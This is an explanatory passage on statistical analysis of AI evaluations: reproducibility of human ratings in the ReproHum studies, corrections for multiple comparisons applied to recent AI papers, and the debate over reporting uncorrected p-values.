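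Si and colleagues compared the AI ideas with the human ones in three ways: treating every review as independent, averaging the reviews of each idea, and taking each reviewer's average difference between AI and human ideas. The table gives the AI's lead in points, with the reported p-value in brackets:

| Measure and AI group | By review | By idea | By reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, agent's choice | 0.80 (<0.01) | 0.76 (0.03) | 0.94 (<0.01) |
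| Novelty, author's choice | 0.97 (<0.001) | 0.92 (<0.01) | 0.86 (<0.01) |
| Excitement, agent's choice | 0.64 (0.04) | 0.62 (0.08) | 0.73 (0.01) |
| Excitement, author's choice | 0.91 (<0.01) | 0.89 (<0.01) | 0.87 (<0.01) |
| Overall, agent's choice | 0.17 (1.00) | 0.14 (1.00) | 0.24 (0.36) |
| Overall, author's choice | 0.66 (0.04) | 0.63 (0.06) | 0.66 (0.01) |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher on novelty in all three analyses. The difference in excitement was significant by review but not by idea for the ideas the agent chose, as was the difference in overall score for those the author chose. Feasibility and expected effectiveness did not differ significantly in any analysis.

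Averaging the reviews of each idea replaced more than 100 reviews per group with 49 averages, but raised the standard error for novelty only from about 0.24 to 0.27. The increase was small because reviewers of the same idea hardly agreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to sort ideas into the top and bottom quarters and checked the result against the other half, agreement was 56%, compared with 50% by chance. Several reviews of one idea were therefore almost as informative as the same number of reviews of different ideas. Pooling ratings does more harm when raters agree about individual outputs, or when the same few people rate everything.

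The p-values by reviewer look stronger partly because they seem to be uncorrected, although the paper describes them as Bonferroni-corrected. For example, a feasibility difference of 0.08 points has a p-value of 0.74. If that value had been corrected for five measures, the raw p-value would be about 0.15 and the standard error about 0.05, far below the 0.24 that the individual reviews imply. Multiplying the listed values by five leaves both novelty results significant, but raises the p-values for excitement for the agent's choice and the overall score for the author's choice to around 0.05.

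Neither of the two averaged analyses fully accounts for variation among both ideas and reviewers. Si and colleagues also fitted mixed models, which they report supported their conclusions. The study included dozens of ideas and dozens of reviewers, so the finding on novelty does not depend on a few of either.

The result depends on the human ideas used for comparison, which were fairly ordinary ones from qualified researchers, not their best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their submission in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

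High scores for a proposal also do not guarantee good research. In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same three researchers recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each an AI or human idea to carry out. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. Between proposal and paper, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas had higher average scores on many measures.

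Changing the unit of analysis could not have revealed this. If reviewers in general overrate a certain kind of proposal, averaging by idea, by reviewer or by both does not remove the error.

### Repeating published evaluations

Researchers need to rerun studies with different people to learn how much the results depend on a particular panel. In the ReproHum project, language-processing labs repeat published human evaluations. The *ReproHum* project page from CiTIUS, a Spanish research centre, describes a plan for more than 50 coordinated reproductions with 20 partner labs.

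*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* reports that only 13% of the papers the organisers considered had low enough barriers and enough obtainable information to be repeated. The organisers also found flaws in all but one of the experiments they selected, serious enough to make them doubt whether repeating the experiments would mean much. They therefore standardised each experiment instead of copying it exactly, and planned for two labs to run the standardised version.

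Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight reproductions of six experiments. Each reproduction covered a single quality on a single data set. They measured how close the scores were with a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a system's original and repeated scores as a percentage of their average, with a correction for small samples. They call values up to about 10 good, values from 10 to 30 medium, and higher values poor. They also counted how many pairs of systems kept their original order:

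| Quality judged | Raters in each study | Coefficient of variation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers for children | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning kept after a change of style | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries, repeat 1 | 4 | 43.5 | 1 of 1 |
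| Overall quality of summaries, repeat 2 | 4 | 23.3 | 0 of 1 |
| Meaning kept in paraphrases, repeat 1 | 120 | 4.8 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning kept in paraphrases, repeat 2 | 120 | 5.1 | 6 of 6 |

(For the paraphrases, 120 is the number of raters in each repeat; the original number is unknown.)

Five of the eight reproductions kept every pair in its original order. Across all eight, 29 of 41 pairs (71%) kept their order, compared with about half expected by chance. In the style study, the system with the highest original score, 90 out of 100, scored lowest in the repeat, with 46. In the study of definitions, two raters originally agreed on an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' outputs. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%.

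How much the scores change in a repeat study does not determine whether the ranking changes. In the readability study, all three systems scored between 0.6 and 0.9 points lower in the repeat. This raised the coefficient of variation, but the order stayed the same, as it would if the new raters were simply stricter. Of the two repeats of the summary study, the one with scores further from the original kept the order, while the one with closer scores reversed it.

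Counting pairs also has a limit, because it treats a near tie like a clear difference. In the repeat study that reversed the ranking of the two summarisers, their average ranks were 1.49 and 1.46. Such a small gap is hardly evidence for either system, so this repeat is better described as failing to find the original difference than as contradicting it.

Belz and colleagues also collected the results for 26 quality criteria from the shared tasks of 2023 to 2025. By their thresholds, eight had good agreement between scores, 13 had medium agreement and five had poor agreement. Some criteria had one repeat and others two, so the values are only roughly comparable. Larger panels tended to have better agreement, and four of the five criteria with poor agreement had two to four raters. But one study with three raters had good agreement on all three of its criteria, and another with more than 130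 raters had poor agreement on a count of contradicted facts.

These rates may be better than those for human evaluations in general, because only studies with enough surviving information could be included, and researchers who keep good records may also run more careful experiments. Belz, Thomson and González Corbelle (2026) presented another round of reproduction studies in the series.

### Whether significant differences held

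The shared task compares scores and rankings, not p-values, so it does not show how often a significant difference is significant again when a study is repeated. One of its eight reproductions, Arvan and Parde (2025) in *ReproHum*, tested this separately. It repeated a comparison of four paraphrasing systems on 200 questions. For every pair of systems, three raters chose which paraphrase was closer in meaning to the original question. The original study recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the repeat used Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform.

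The ranking was the same as in the original, and the differences were again significant. All six pairs of systems differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons. The p-value was 0.019 for the second and third systems and below 0.001 for the other five pairs.

That p-value is somewhat too low because Arvan and Parde used an analysis of variance that treats the four systems' scores as independent. They are not independent, because one system's win on a question is always another's loss, so the scores for each question add up to zero. Allowing for this raises the standard error by about 15% and the p-value to about 0.06. The five clear differences would remain significant, but the narrowest would become borderline, as expected, since small differences are the hardest to replicate.

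The paraphrase study was a favourable case because it had 120 raters and asked them only to choose between two sentences. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce an evaluation of how fluently language models continue a text. Their participants were more inclined than the original ones to prefer one of the responses. The researchers had limited information about the original study and could not recruit from the same pool, so the raters or the procedure may explain the difference.

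### When two repeats disagree

Repeating a human evaluation once does not always show whether its results are reproducible. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examined three evaluations, each repeated by two labs. In every case, one repeat agreed strongly with the original and the other did not.

In one of the three, raters ranked three explanations of a fact-check by how well they covered the important points. The explanation that came first in the original study, with an average rank of 1.46, also came first in one repeat, with 1.58, but came last in the other, with 2.18. Each study had only three raters. Panels that small can easily disagree if people differ in which system they favour, much as the winner in the emoji study changed when one rater left.

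Small panels can't explain every disagreement between studies. The original study in another of the evaluations, which compared summaries of basketball games, had 206 raters. One repeat confirmed that summaries from a simple template were the worst, but the other ranked them best. With so many raters, the disagreement is more likely to come from a difference in the procedure or in how carefully the raters worked than from chance differences in taste.

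Huidrom and Belz had groups of language models rate the same outputs to judge between the repeats. In all three cases, the models agreed with the original study and with the repeat that matched it. Huidrom and Belz conclude that the other repeat's results are probably wrong. The evidence for this is reasonable but not conclusive, because language models may share a preference with the original raters, such as for fluent text, that other people do not have. The fact-check case also had only three systems to rank, so strong agreement could easily arise by chance.

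### A repeat of audio-based translation ratings

Researchers can also repeat their own study before publishing it. Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) did this in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, which tested a new way of rating translations. Nine machine systems and one human translator had translated German texts into English. Crowdworkers read a reference translation and scored from 0 to 100 how well the output expressed its meaning. They read the output in one condition and heard a synthetic voice speak it in the other. About a fifth of the workers passed the quality checks, leaving 42 people in the text condition and 48 in the audio condition.

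Haq and colleagues ran the audio condition twice and describe the correlation between the runs as weak but positive. They take this as a sign of reliability because it was slightly higher than the correlation they give for text. But the text correlation is between text ratings and audio ratings, not between two runs of the text condition, so the comparison can't show that audio ratings are more repeatable than text ratings. They also do not report whether the ranking or the significant differences held in the second audio run. Both could have held despite the weak correlation between individual scores, because averaging hundreds of scores per system removes much of the noise.

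The paper's abstract says that audio identified significant differences "in some cases", and its introduction claims a "substantially greater ability" to detect them. The tables show a smaller advantage. Of the 45 pairs of systems, 23 differed significantly with audio and 21 with text. Nine of the significant differences in each condition involved the human translation, which crowdworkers rated lowest both times. Among the machine systems, 12 differences were significant with text, and only five of those were also significant with audio.

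Haq and colleagues used lenient tests, one-sided rank-sum tests on individual scores. These do not account for the pairing of scores by translated segment or for each worker supplying many scores. Some of the significant differences that appeared in only one condition may therefore be false positives.

The organisers of the 2022 translation competition had also asked crowdworkers to rate the same systems from text, so the official results offer another check. The organisers collected 2,100 scores per system, compared with about 410 in the new text condition. The two rankings have a correlation of −0.16. The official first-placed system came ninth in the new ranking, and the official last-placed system came third. Haq and colleagues attribute such gaps to their smaller sample, but the two evaluations also used different workers and different selections of text, which may have contributed.

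## What correction for multiple comparisons changes in published results

A study that runs many tests is likely to produce false positives even if every test is sound. *See Before You Code* compares OmniManim with two rivals, GPT-5.4 and Code2Video, on seven dimensions, which makes 14 tests. If none of the 14 differences were real, each test would have a 95% chance of giving a p-value above 0.05. If the tests were also independent, the chance that all 14 did so would be 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, which leaves a 51% chance of at least one false positive.

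The tests are correlated because both sets of comparisons use the same OmniManim scores, and because a student who likes a video will probably score it highly on several dimensions. False positives therefore tend to occur together, so fewer studies have any, but those that do have more. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive would fall to about 35%, but the average number would still be 14 × 0.05 = 0.7.

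Researchers can reduce these risks by correcting the p-values. They first choose a family, the set of tests over which they want to control errors. Most corrections control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the family. Others control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

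The running example compares three systems, so its family has three pairwise tests. Suppose that B's mean minus C's is +2/3, +2/3, −1/3, +4/3, +1, −1/3, +2/3 and +5/3 on tasks 1 to 8, which fits the order of B and C given earlier for each task. The signed-rank p-values are then 0.0078 for A against C, 0.031 for B against C and 0.086 for A against B.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Equivalently, an analyst can multiply each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1, and call the result significant if this adjusted p-value is below 0.05. The correction works because the chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the chances for each test. With 14 tests at a threshold of 0.05/14, that sum is at most 0.05, no matter how the tests are correlated.

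Sture Holm published a less strict procedure in 1979. For a family of *m* tests, it has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by *m*, the next by *m* − 1, and so on, until the largest is multiplied by 1.
3. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, raise it to match.
4. Call a result significant if its adjusted value is below 0.05.

Holm's procedure controls the same error rate as Bonferroni's. Suppose *k* of the *m* null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the smallest p-value among those *k*, it can have passed at most *m* − *k* others, so it multiplies that p-value by at least *k*. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the *k* p-values to be below 0.05/*k*, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Holm's adjusted p-values are never larger than Bonferroni's, so the main reasons to use Bonferroni are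 that it is simpler and extends easily to confidence intervals.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, controls the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the p-value in position *i* by *m*/*i*.
3. Working back from the largest, lower any adjusted value that is higher than the one after it.
4. Call a result significant if its adjusted value is below 0.05.

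The multiplier comes from an estimate of the share of accepted results that are false positives. If an analyst runs *m* tests and accepts every p-value up to a cut-off *t*, the expected number of false positives is at most *mt*. If *i* results meet the cut-off, false positives make up at most about *mt*/*i* of them. The procedure chooses the highest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below 5%.

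The three procedures give these adjusted p-values in the running example:

| Comparison | Raw | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.0078 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| B and C | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| A and B | 0.086 | 0.26 | 0.086 | 0.086 |

The difference between B and C is significant only under Benjamini–Hochberg, which offers weaker protection against false positives. A false discovery rate of 5% allows about one false positive among 20 significant results. The proof that the method controls this rate covers only independent tests and certain kinds of positive correlation. Two-sided tests on correlated ratings can fail to meet these conditions, although in practice the rate rarely rises much above its target.

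### Using the correlation between dimensions

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible relationship between the tests, so they are stricter than necessary when raters' scores on different dimensions rise and fall together. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described a permutation method in 1993 that estimates the effect of this correlation from the data. To compare two systems on seven dimensions, the analyst can proceed as follows:

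1. Calculate the raw p-value for each dimension.
2. Toss a coin for each task. On heads, swap the two systems' scores on all seven dimensions, which reverses the signs of all seven differences.
3. Recalculate the seven p-values and record the smallest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. For each dimension, find the share of repetitions in which the smallest p-value was no larger than that dimension's raw p-value. This share is the adjusted p-value.

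Swapping all seven dimensions together preserves their correlation. If two dimensions had identical scores, they would have identical p-values in every repetition, so including both would not make the correction stricter. A stepwise version removes each dimension from the calculation once it has been adjusted, much as Holm's procedure reduces its multiplier.

The Westfall–Young correction allows a higher p-value threshold than Bonferroni when tests are correlated, but the difference is small unless the rated dimensions are nearly interchangeable. With seven tests, Bonferroni requires a raw p-value below 0.007. The Westfall–Young threshold is about 0.009 if the test results have a correlation of 0.5, and about 0.02 if the correlation is 0.9.

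Like the signed-rank test, the method assumes that the two systems are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. With three systems, shuffling all the labels within a task would let the third affect the comparison of the other two, a problem that mean-rank tests also have. The analyst can avoid this by running the method separately for each rival and, if there are two rivals, halving the significance threshold. Readers can seldom apply the method themselves because it requires every system's mean on every task and dimension, whereas Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg need only the raw p-values.

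### The 14 OmniManim tests

*See Before You Code* reports enough p-values for readers to apply those three procedures. The researchers ran each signed-rank test on 60 differences in task means. They marked significant results with asterisks based on the raw p-values, and their description of the analysis does not mention a correction. A positive lead means that OmniManim scored higher on the scale from 0 to 100:

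| Dimension | Lead over GPT-5.4 | Raw p-value | Lead over Code2Video | Raw p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the topic | +1.1 | 0.128 | +3.2 | 0.032 |
| Clarity | +0.5 | 0.134 | +12.7 | <0.0001 |
| Engagement | +12.5 | <0.001 | +14.9 | <0.001 |
| Freedom from overlap | +16.4 | 0.003 | +32.1 | <0.00001 |
| Layout | +8.3 | 0.041 | +21.4 | <0.00001 |
| Smoothness | −1.2 | 0.234 | +1.6 | 0.352 |
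| Visual consistency | −2.4 | 0.172 | +2.3 | 0.062 |

Eight of the 14 raw p-values are below 0.05. If all 14 tests form one family, six of the eight remain significant under Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg. Of these six, the lead over GPT-5.4 on overlap is closest to the threshold, with a Bonferroni-adjusted p-value of 14 × 0.003 = 0.042. Rounding doesn't affect this result, because a p-value reported as 0.003 is below 0.0035, and 14 × 0.0035 is 0.049. The other five p-values are reported only as upper limits, but those limits are low enough to remain significant after correction.

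The other two results are no longer significant under any of the three procedures. OmniManim's lead over Code2Video on relevance has adjusted p-values of 0.45 under Bonferroni, 0.26 under Holm and 0.064 under Benjamini–Hochberg. Its lead over GPT-5.4 on layout has adjusted p-values of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.072.

The Westfall–Young method probably would not restore significance to either result. In the stepwise version, applied to the seven comparisons with Code2Video, relevance is tested alongside visual consistency and smoothness after the four clearest results. By a normal approximation, a raw p-value of 0.032 would be significant at that step only if the three test results had correlations above 0.9, even without a further correction for having two rivals. Correlations that high are hard to reconcile with raw p-values of 0.032, 0.062 and 0.352.

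Correction only slightly weakens the OmniManim paper's main claim about the ratings, which is that the gains favour engagement and spatial presentation. OmniManim's leads over Code2Video and GPT-5.4 on engagement and overlap remain significant, as does its lead over Code2Video on layout. Its layout lead over GPT-5.4 is no longer significant. The paper also says that GPT-5.4 "retains higher" scores for smoothness and visual consistency. GPT-5.4's averages are higher on both, but neither difference was significant even before correction.

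None of these procedures can correct a raw p-value that is wrong. If it is too small because the test treats the raters as fixed, the adjusted p-value will be too small as well. This problem is probably minor here, with 100 students, but it could matter far more than the correction in a study with three raters.

### How the choice of family decides the result

Nothing in the mathematics requires the 14 tests to form one family. A researcher could treat the comparisons with each rival as a separate study of seven tests. Someone interested in each quality separately could make a family of the two tests on each dimension. The two doubtful results have different adjusted p-values under each choice:

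| Family | Procedure | Relevance, against Code2Video | Layout, against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 tests | Holm | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| All 14 tests | Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.064 | 0.072 |
| Seven tests for each rival | Holm | 0.096 | 0.21 |
| Seven tests for each rival | Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| Two tests for each dimension | Holm | 0.064 | 0.041 |
| Two tests for each dimension | Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.064 | 0.041 |

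Applying Holm's procedure within each dimension makes the layout result against GPT-5.4 significant again. With two comparisons, Holm doubles only the smaller p-value. For layout, that is the one against Code2Video, which is below 0.00001, so the 0.041 against GPT-5.4 is unchanged. For relevance, the raw p-values are 0.032 and 0.128, so Holm raises the 0.032 to 0.064.

Applying Benjamini–Hochberg separately to each rival's seven comparisons does the reverse. The procedure multiplies a p-value by a smaller factor when more of the other p-values are below it. Four of the other six comparisons with Code2Video have tiny p-values, so it multiplies 0.032 by 7/5, which gives 0.045. Only two comparisons with GPT-5.4 have p-values below 0.041, so it multiplies 0.041 by 7/3, which gives 0.096.

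Correcting within smaller families of tests gives a weaker guarantee for the study as a whole. Holm's procedure within each dimension limits the chance of a false positive to 5% per dimension, but the chance across seven dimensions could still reach 30%, as with seven separate Friedman tests. An analyst who chose the family after seeing the p-values could pick one that kept a favoured result significant, so the choice is more convincing when researchers make it beforehand.

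The choice of family matters even more for the paper's overall score, which is not among the 14 tests because it is the average of the seven dimensions. The paper highlights OmniManim's five-point overall lead over GPT-5.4, which has a raw p-value of 0.009. Adding the two overall comparisons to the family makes 16 tests and gives this lead a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.081. If the researchers had named the overall score in advance as their main outcome, the two overall comparisons could have formed their own family, and the adjusted p-value would have stayed at 0.009.

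### Four other approaches from 2026

Other recent papers have treated multiple tests in quite different ways. *AeSlides* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to produce slides with better layouts and compared it with seven other systems. *SLIDEFORGE* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that restyles existing slide decks. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a package of research instructions and tools improves the analyses that AI systems write. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) tested files that describe a named expert's public work for an AI agent to use.

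| Paper | Who gave the scores | Tests | Family and correction | Effect on the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | People with experience in slide design | 7 signed-rank tests | All 7, Holm | No verdict changed |
| Zheng and colleagues | Unclear, probably an AI model | 14 signed-rank tests | All 14, Holm | No verdict changed |
| Yao and colleagues | Two experts and four non-experts | 5 outcomes | No correction, declared exploratory | Main outcome not significant even without correction |
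| Kassis | Four AI models | 6 comparisons per experiment | Each experiment, Holm, with raw p-values also reported | No claim of better advice |

In the *AeSlides* evaluation, people saw all the systems' slides for a request together, in random order and with the systems' names hidden. The new model averaged 3.56, against 3.44 for its closest competitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Holm's correction, its lead was significant over every system except Claude, for which the adjusted p-value was 0.067.

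The comparison with Claude was not significant even before the Holm correction. Claude's adjusted p-value is the only one above 0.05, so its raw p-value must be the largest of the seven. Holm multiplies the largest p-value by 1, so the raw value is also 0.067. The other six results were significant after correction, so they must have been significant before it. The paper's abstract describes the new model as "edging out" Claude, even though that difference was not significant.

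The choice of test mattered more than the correction. Pan and colleagues also ran paired *t*-tests with Holm's correction, and the lead over each of the seven systems, including Claude, was significant. Yet the bootstrap interval for the average lead over Claude included zero. This is surprising because both methods assess the average difference and usually agree. The *t*-test result may have been very close to the threshold, or the test may have been one-sided. Either way, the evidence for a lead over Claude is weak.

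In *SLIDEFORGE*, Zheng and colleagues compared their agent with two other systems on six dimensions and an overall score, and 13 of the 14 differences were significant after Holm correction. The exception was consistency of style across a deck, compared with AutoPresent, which had an adjusted p-value of 0.157. This must also be the raw value, because Holm multiplies the largest p-value by one. The next largest adjusted p-value is 0.012, which is double the raw value of 0.006. A Bonferroni correction would have raised that 0.006 to 0.084, so the choice between Bonferroni and Holm did affect whether this difference was significant.

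The paper presents these as tests of human ratings, but they probably used Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores. The tests cover 87 decks, whereas the human study drew only 30. Claude had separately scored the restyled decks on the same six dimensions, using a test set of 89. The one non-significant result was for consistency across a deck, which was also the only dimension on which Claude scored AutoPresent above the new agent, 7.06 to 6.88. If the tests did use Claude's scores, the small p-values are strong evidence about how Claude rates the decks but not direct evidence about how people do. The eight human participants did give the agent the highest average, 7.91 out of 10 against 6.91 and 5.34 for its rivals, but the paper reports no separate tests for those ratings.

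Yao and colleagues stated that they chose not to correct for multiple comparisons. They had AI systems plan an analysis of lung cancer data, which produced nine outputs without an extra package and 12 with it. Two experts rated overall quality, the main outcome, on a seven-point scale. The outputs with the package scored 0.39 points higher on average (p = 0.156, bootstrap interval −0.04 to 0.90). Correction could only have raised that p-value, so omitting it did not affect the main conclusion.

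Yao and colleagues compared five outcomes, and only the experts' rating of the methods had a 95% interval that excluded zero (0.12 to 0.95). A Bonferroni correction would widen the 95% intervals to 99% ones, lowering the bottom of this interval to about zero. Yao and colleagues treat all their results as reasons for further research, which is appropriate for evidence this weak. They also used only one research task, a limitation that correcting for multiple comparisons can't address.

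Kassis reports both raw and Holm-adjusted p-values. AI judges compared answers written with an expert file against answers from three simpler conditions, both for quality and for how much they sounded like the expert. Kassis corrected for these six comparisons as one family within each experiment, but did not correct across experiments. On engineering tasks, none of the six was significant after correction, and Kassis calls the question of quality unresolved.

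Correction for multiple comparisons doesn't address some of the uncertainty in these results. Four AI models judged the same 112 pairs of answers for how much they sounded like the expert. Two significantly preferred answers based on a model's general impression of the person, and two found no difference. A study with only one of these judges would have reported a result that depended on which judge it used, so Kassis accepts a finding only if all the judges agree. In another experiment, the main judge seemed to prefer answers written without the file. But a signed-rank test with the six prompts as the units of analysis gave a p-value of 0.094, so Kassis dropped the claim that such files make advice worse.

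Correction had a clearer effect in the emoji study, where six of the 19 significant differences between systems were no longer significant afterward. Many of the differences in that study were small. In *AeSlides* and *SLIDEFORGE*, most differences were large relative to their standard errors, so a stricter threshold changed little.

### Whether the lost differences were real

Correction shows which results meet a stricter standard of evidence, but not which of the others were false positives. The share of results that lose significance despite reflecting real differences depends on how many of the differences tested are real, which the researchers don't know.

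A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a study makes 14 tests, and each real difference is large enough for an uncorrected test to detect it with 80% power. Under Bonferroni, the power falls to about 45%. The table shows what happens to the results that were significant before correction:

| Real differences among the 14 | Average number of results lost | Share of lost results that are real |
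|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 36% |
| 7 | 2.7 | 88% |

The results that lose significance after correction are nearly all real differences if half of the differences tested are real, but mostly false positives if only one is.

The OmniManim study is probably closer to the last row. If there were no real differences, we would expect 0.7 raw p-values below 0.05, but there were eight, several of them tiny. This makes it more plausible that the leads on relevance and layout were real too, but the evidence for either one is still not strong, because p-values of 0.032 and 0.041 are weak on their own.

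*See Before You Code* also scored layout automatically on all 500 requirements in its benchmark, and OmniManim scored 0.931, compared with 0.778 for GPT-5.4 on its own. This supports the layout lead that was no longer significant after correction. But the automatic score measures only crowding and how much content touches the frame's edges, so it is an imperfect guide to how students would rate new videos. The lead over Code2Video on relevance matters less in practice, even if it is real, because the two systems averaged 92.9 and 89.7 out of 100.

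## The dispute over reporting raw p-values

*See Before You Code* reported 14 raw p-values without describing any correction, and many epidemiologists would defend that choice. They argue that correction addresses a question few researchers ask, hides real differences and depends on an arbitrary count of tests. Defenders of correction reply that researchers who run many tests and highlight the significant results will mislead readers far more often than the 5% threshold suggests.

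### Whether correction tests the wrong hypothesis

The best-known argument against correction comes from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), he wrote that routine correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis", which makes chance the first explanation for anything researchers observe, whereas empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws. He concluded that researchers who study real observations rather than random numbers will make fewer errors of interpretation if they do not correct.

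Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, made a more technical version of this argument. Perneger wrote that if researchers compare two groups on 20 variables, a Bonferroni correction tests only whether the groups are identical on all 20. A significant result would show that they differ on at least one variable, but "we cannot say which, or even how many, variables differ".

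Perneger is wrong about this. Frane (2020) points out in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* that the description fits a single overall test, such as a Friedman test. Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures limit the chance of even one false positive, no matter how many of the differences are real, so researchers can use them to say which variables differ.

The statistician Jelle Goeman makes the same point in *Review of "When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing"* (2022), using a comic strip in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne. If no colour causes acne, uncorrected tests will produce at least one false positive 64% of the time. If two of the colours do cause it, the chance of a false positive is still 60%, because any of the other 18 can produce one.

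Rothman's argument is stronger if exact equality is rare. Two AI systems almost certainly differ a little on every dimension, so strictly speaking there may be no false positives to prevent. But researchers can still get the direction wrong. If two systems are almost equal on 14 dimensions, each test has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant advantage for the slightly worse system. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 30%.

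### Why the number of tests can matter

Perneger mainly objects that correction makes the meaning of a result depend on what else the researchers tested. Perneger calls this absurd, because "Evidence in data is what the data say". For example, a difference in remission rates between two cancer treatments might be significant if the researchers tested only remission, but not if they also tested survival, quality of life and complications.

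The number of tests matters when someone picks a result because it is the strongest. If the systems do not differ, a single test chosen beforehand would rarely give a p-value as low as 0.04, but the lowest of 14 p-values will often be that low. A teacher who wants clear videos and looks only at the clarity result has no reason to discount it because students also rated smoothness. Someone who scans all the results to find where a system does well should take the number of tests into account.

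Perneger also asks which tests a correction should count. These could include unpublished tests, tests in other papers based on the same data, or every test the researchers have ever run. Perneger predicts that if correction became routine, some researchers would publish one p-value at a time to avoid it, and journals would need a section for "P value updates".

Frane replies that the choice of family is "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", like the choice of sample size. Counting every test in a career as one family and treating each test as the only one are both extreme. Shaffer (1995), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, also takes a middle position, accepting that some error control is necessary but not over every comparison researchers could have made.

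The objection has some merit, because the choice of family determined whether two of OmniManim's leads were significant. But it doesn't justify using raw p-values, since that is also a choice of family, with each test treated as its own.

Perneger accepts correction in a few situations, including when researchers search for associations without a prior hypothesis or repeat one test in many subgroups. A rating study can easily become a subgroup analysis. OmniManim's 60 tasks came from nine disciplines, so testing each discipline separately would turn 14 comparisons into 126.

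### What each error costs

Rothman and Perneger both stress that correction makes researchers miss real differences. Many papers repeat this point, and Frane found an identical sentence in nine that cited Rothman to justify uncorrected tests. Frane objects that loosening the threshold by any amount would detect more differences, so greater power alone can't justify it. Frane thinks the proper remedy is a larger sample.

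But the best threshold for a given sample depends on the cost of each kind of error. The table below returns to a study with 14 tests, in which an uncorrected test detects each real difference with 80% power and a Bonferroni correction lowers that to about 45%:

| Real differences among the 14 | False positives avoided by correcting | Extra real differences missed | Correction pays if one false positive costs as much as |
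|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.6 missed differences |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 2 missed differences |
| 7 | 0.33 | 2.4 | 7 missed differences |
| 12 | 0.09 | 4.1 | 45 missed differences |

In *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* (2019), Greenland and Hofman argue that much of the dispute is about the relative harms of false positives and missed effects. They consider Bonferroni justified only where real effects are very rare, false positives are far more harmful than missed effects for everyone involved, and power of a few percent is acceptable. Such low power is easier to accept in a search through thousands of hypotheses than in a study with 14 tests. In *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking* (2021), Greenland adds that people with different stakes will inevitably disagree about which correction is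 appropriate.

Researchers who present a new AI system benefit from every statistically significant lead it shows, so raw p-values suit them. A false lead does them little harm, but it may do much more harm to a company that pays to switch systems. For a team choosing which of its own prototypes to develop further, a false lead may do less harm than a missed one, because discarding a better system could be worse than testing a slightly weaker one again.

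### Three kinds of claim

Whether researchers need to correct also depends on what they claim. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, distinguishes claims about one hypothesis, claims that at least one of several hypotheses is true, and claims that all of them are. The table applies the three to the seven dimensions of *See Before You Code*, with each rival treated separately:

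| Claim about OmniManim | Evidence required | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Code2Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on clarity | p-value for clarity below 0.05 | Not supported (0.134) | Supported (<0.0001) |
| Better on at least one dimension | Smallest p-value below 0.05/7, or 0.007 | Supported (<0.001) | Supported (<0.00001) |
| Better on every dimension | Every p-value below 0.05, with OmniManim ahead | Not supported (largest is 0.234) | Not supported (largest is 0.352) |

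A claim about clarity alone needs no correction because it has only one chance to be a false positive, but a claim about at least one of the seven dimensions has seven chances and does need correction. Perneger accepts the same reasoning for a factory that takes 20 samples from a batch of light bulbs and rejects the batch if any sample has too many faulty bulbs. Without a stricter limit, the factory would discard too many good batches.

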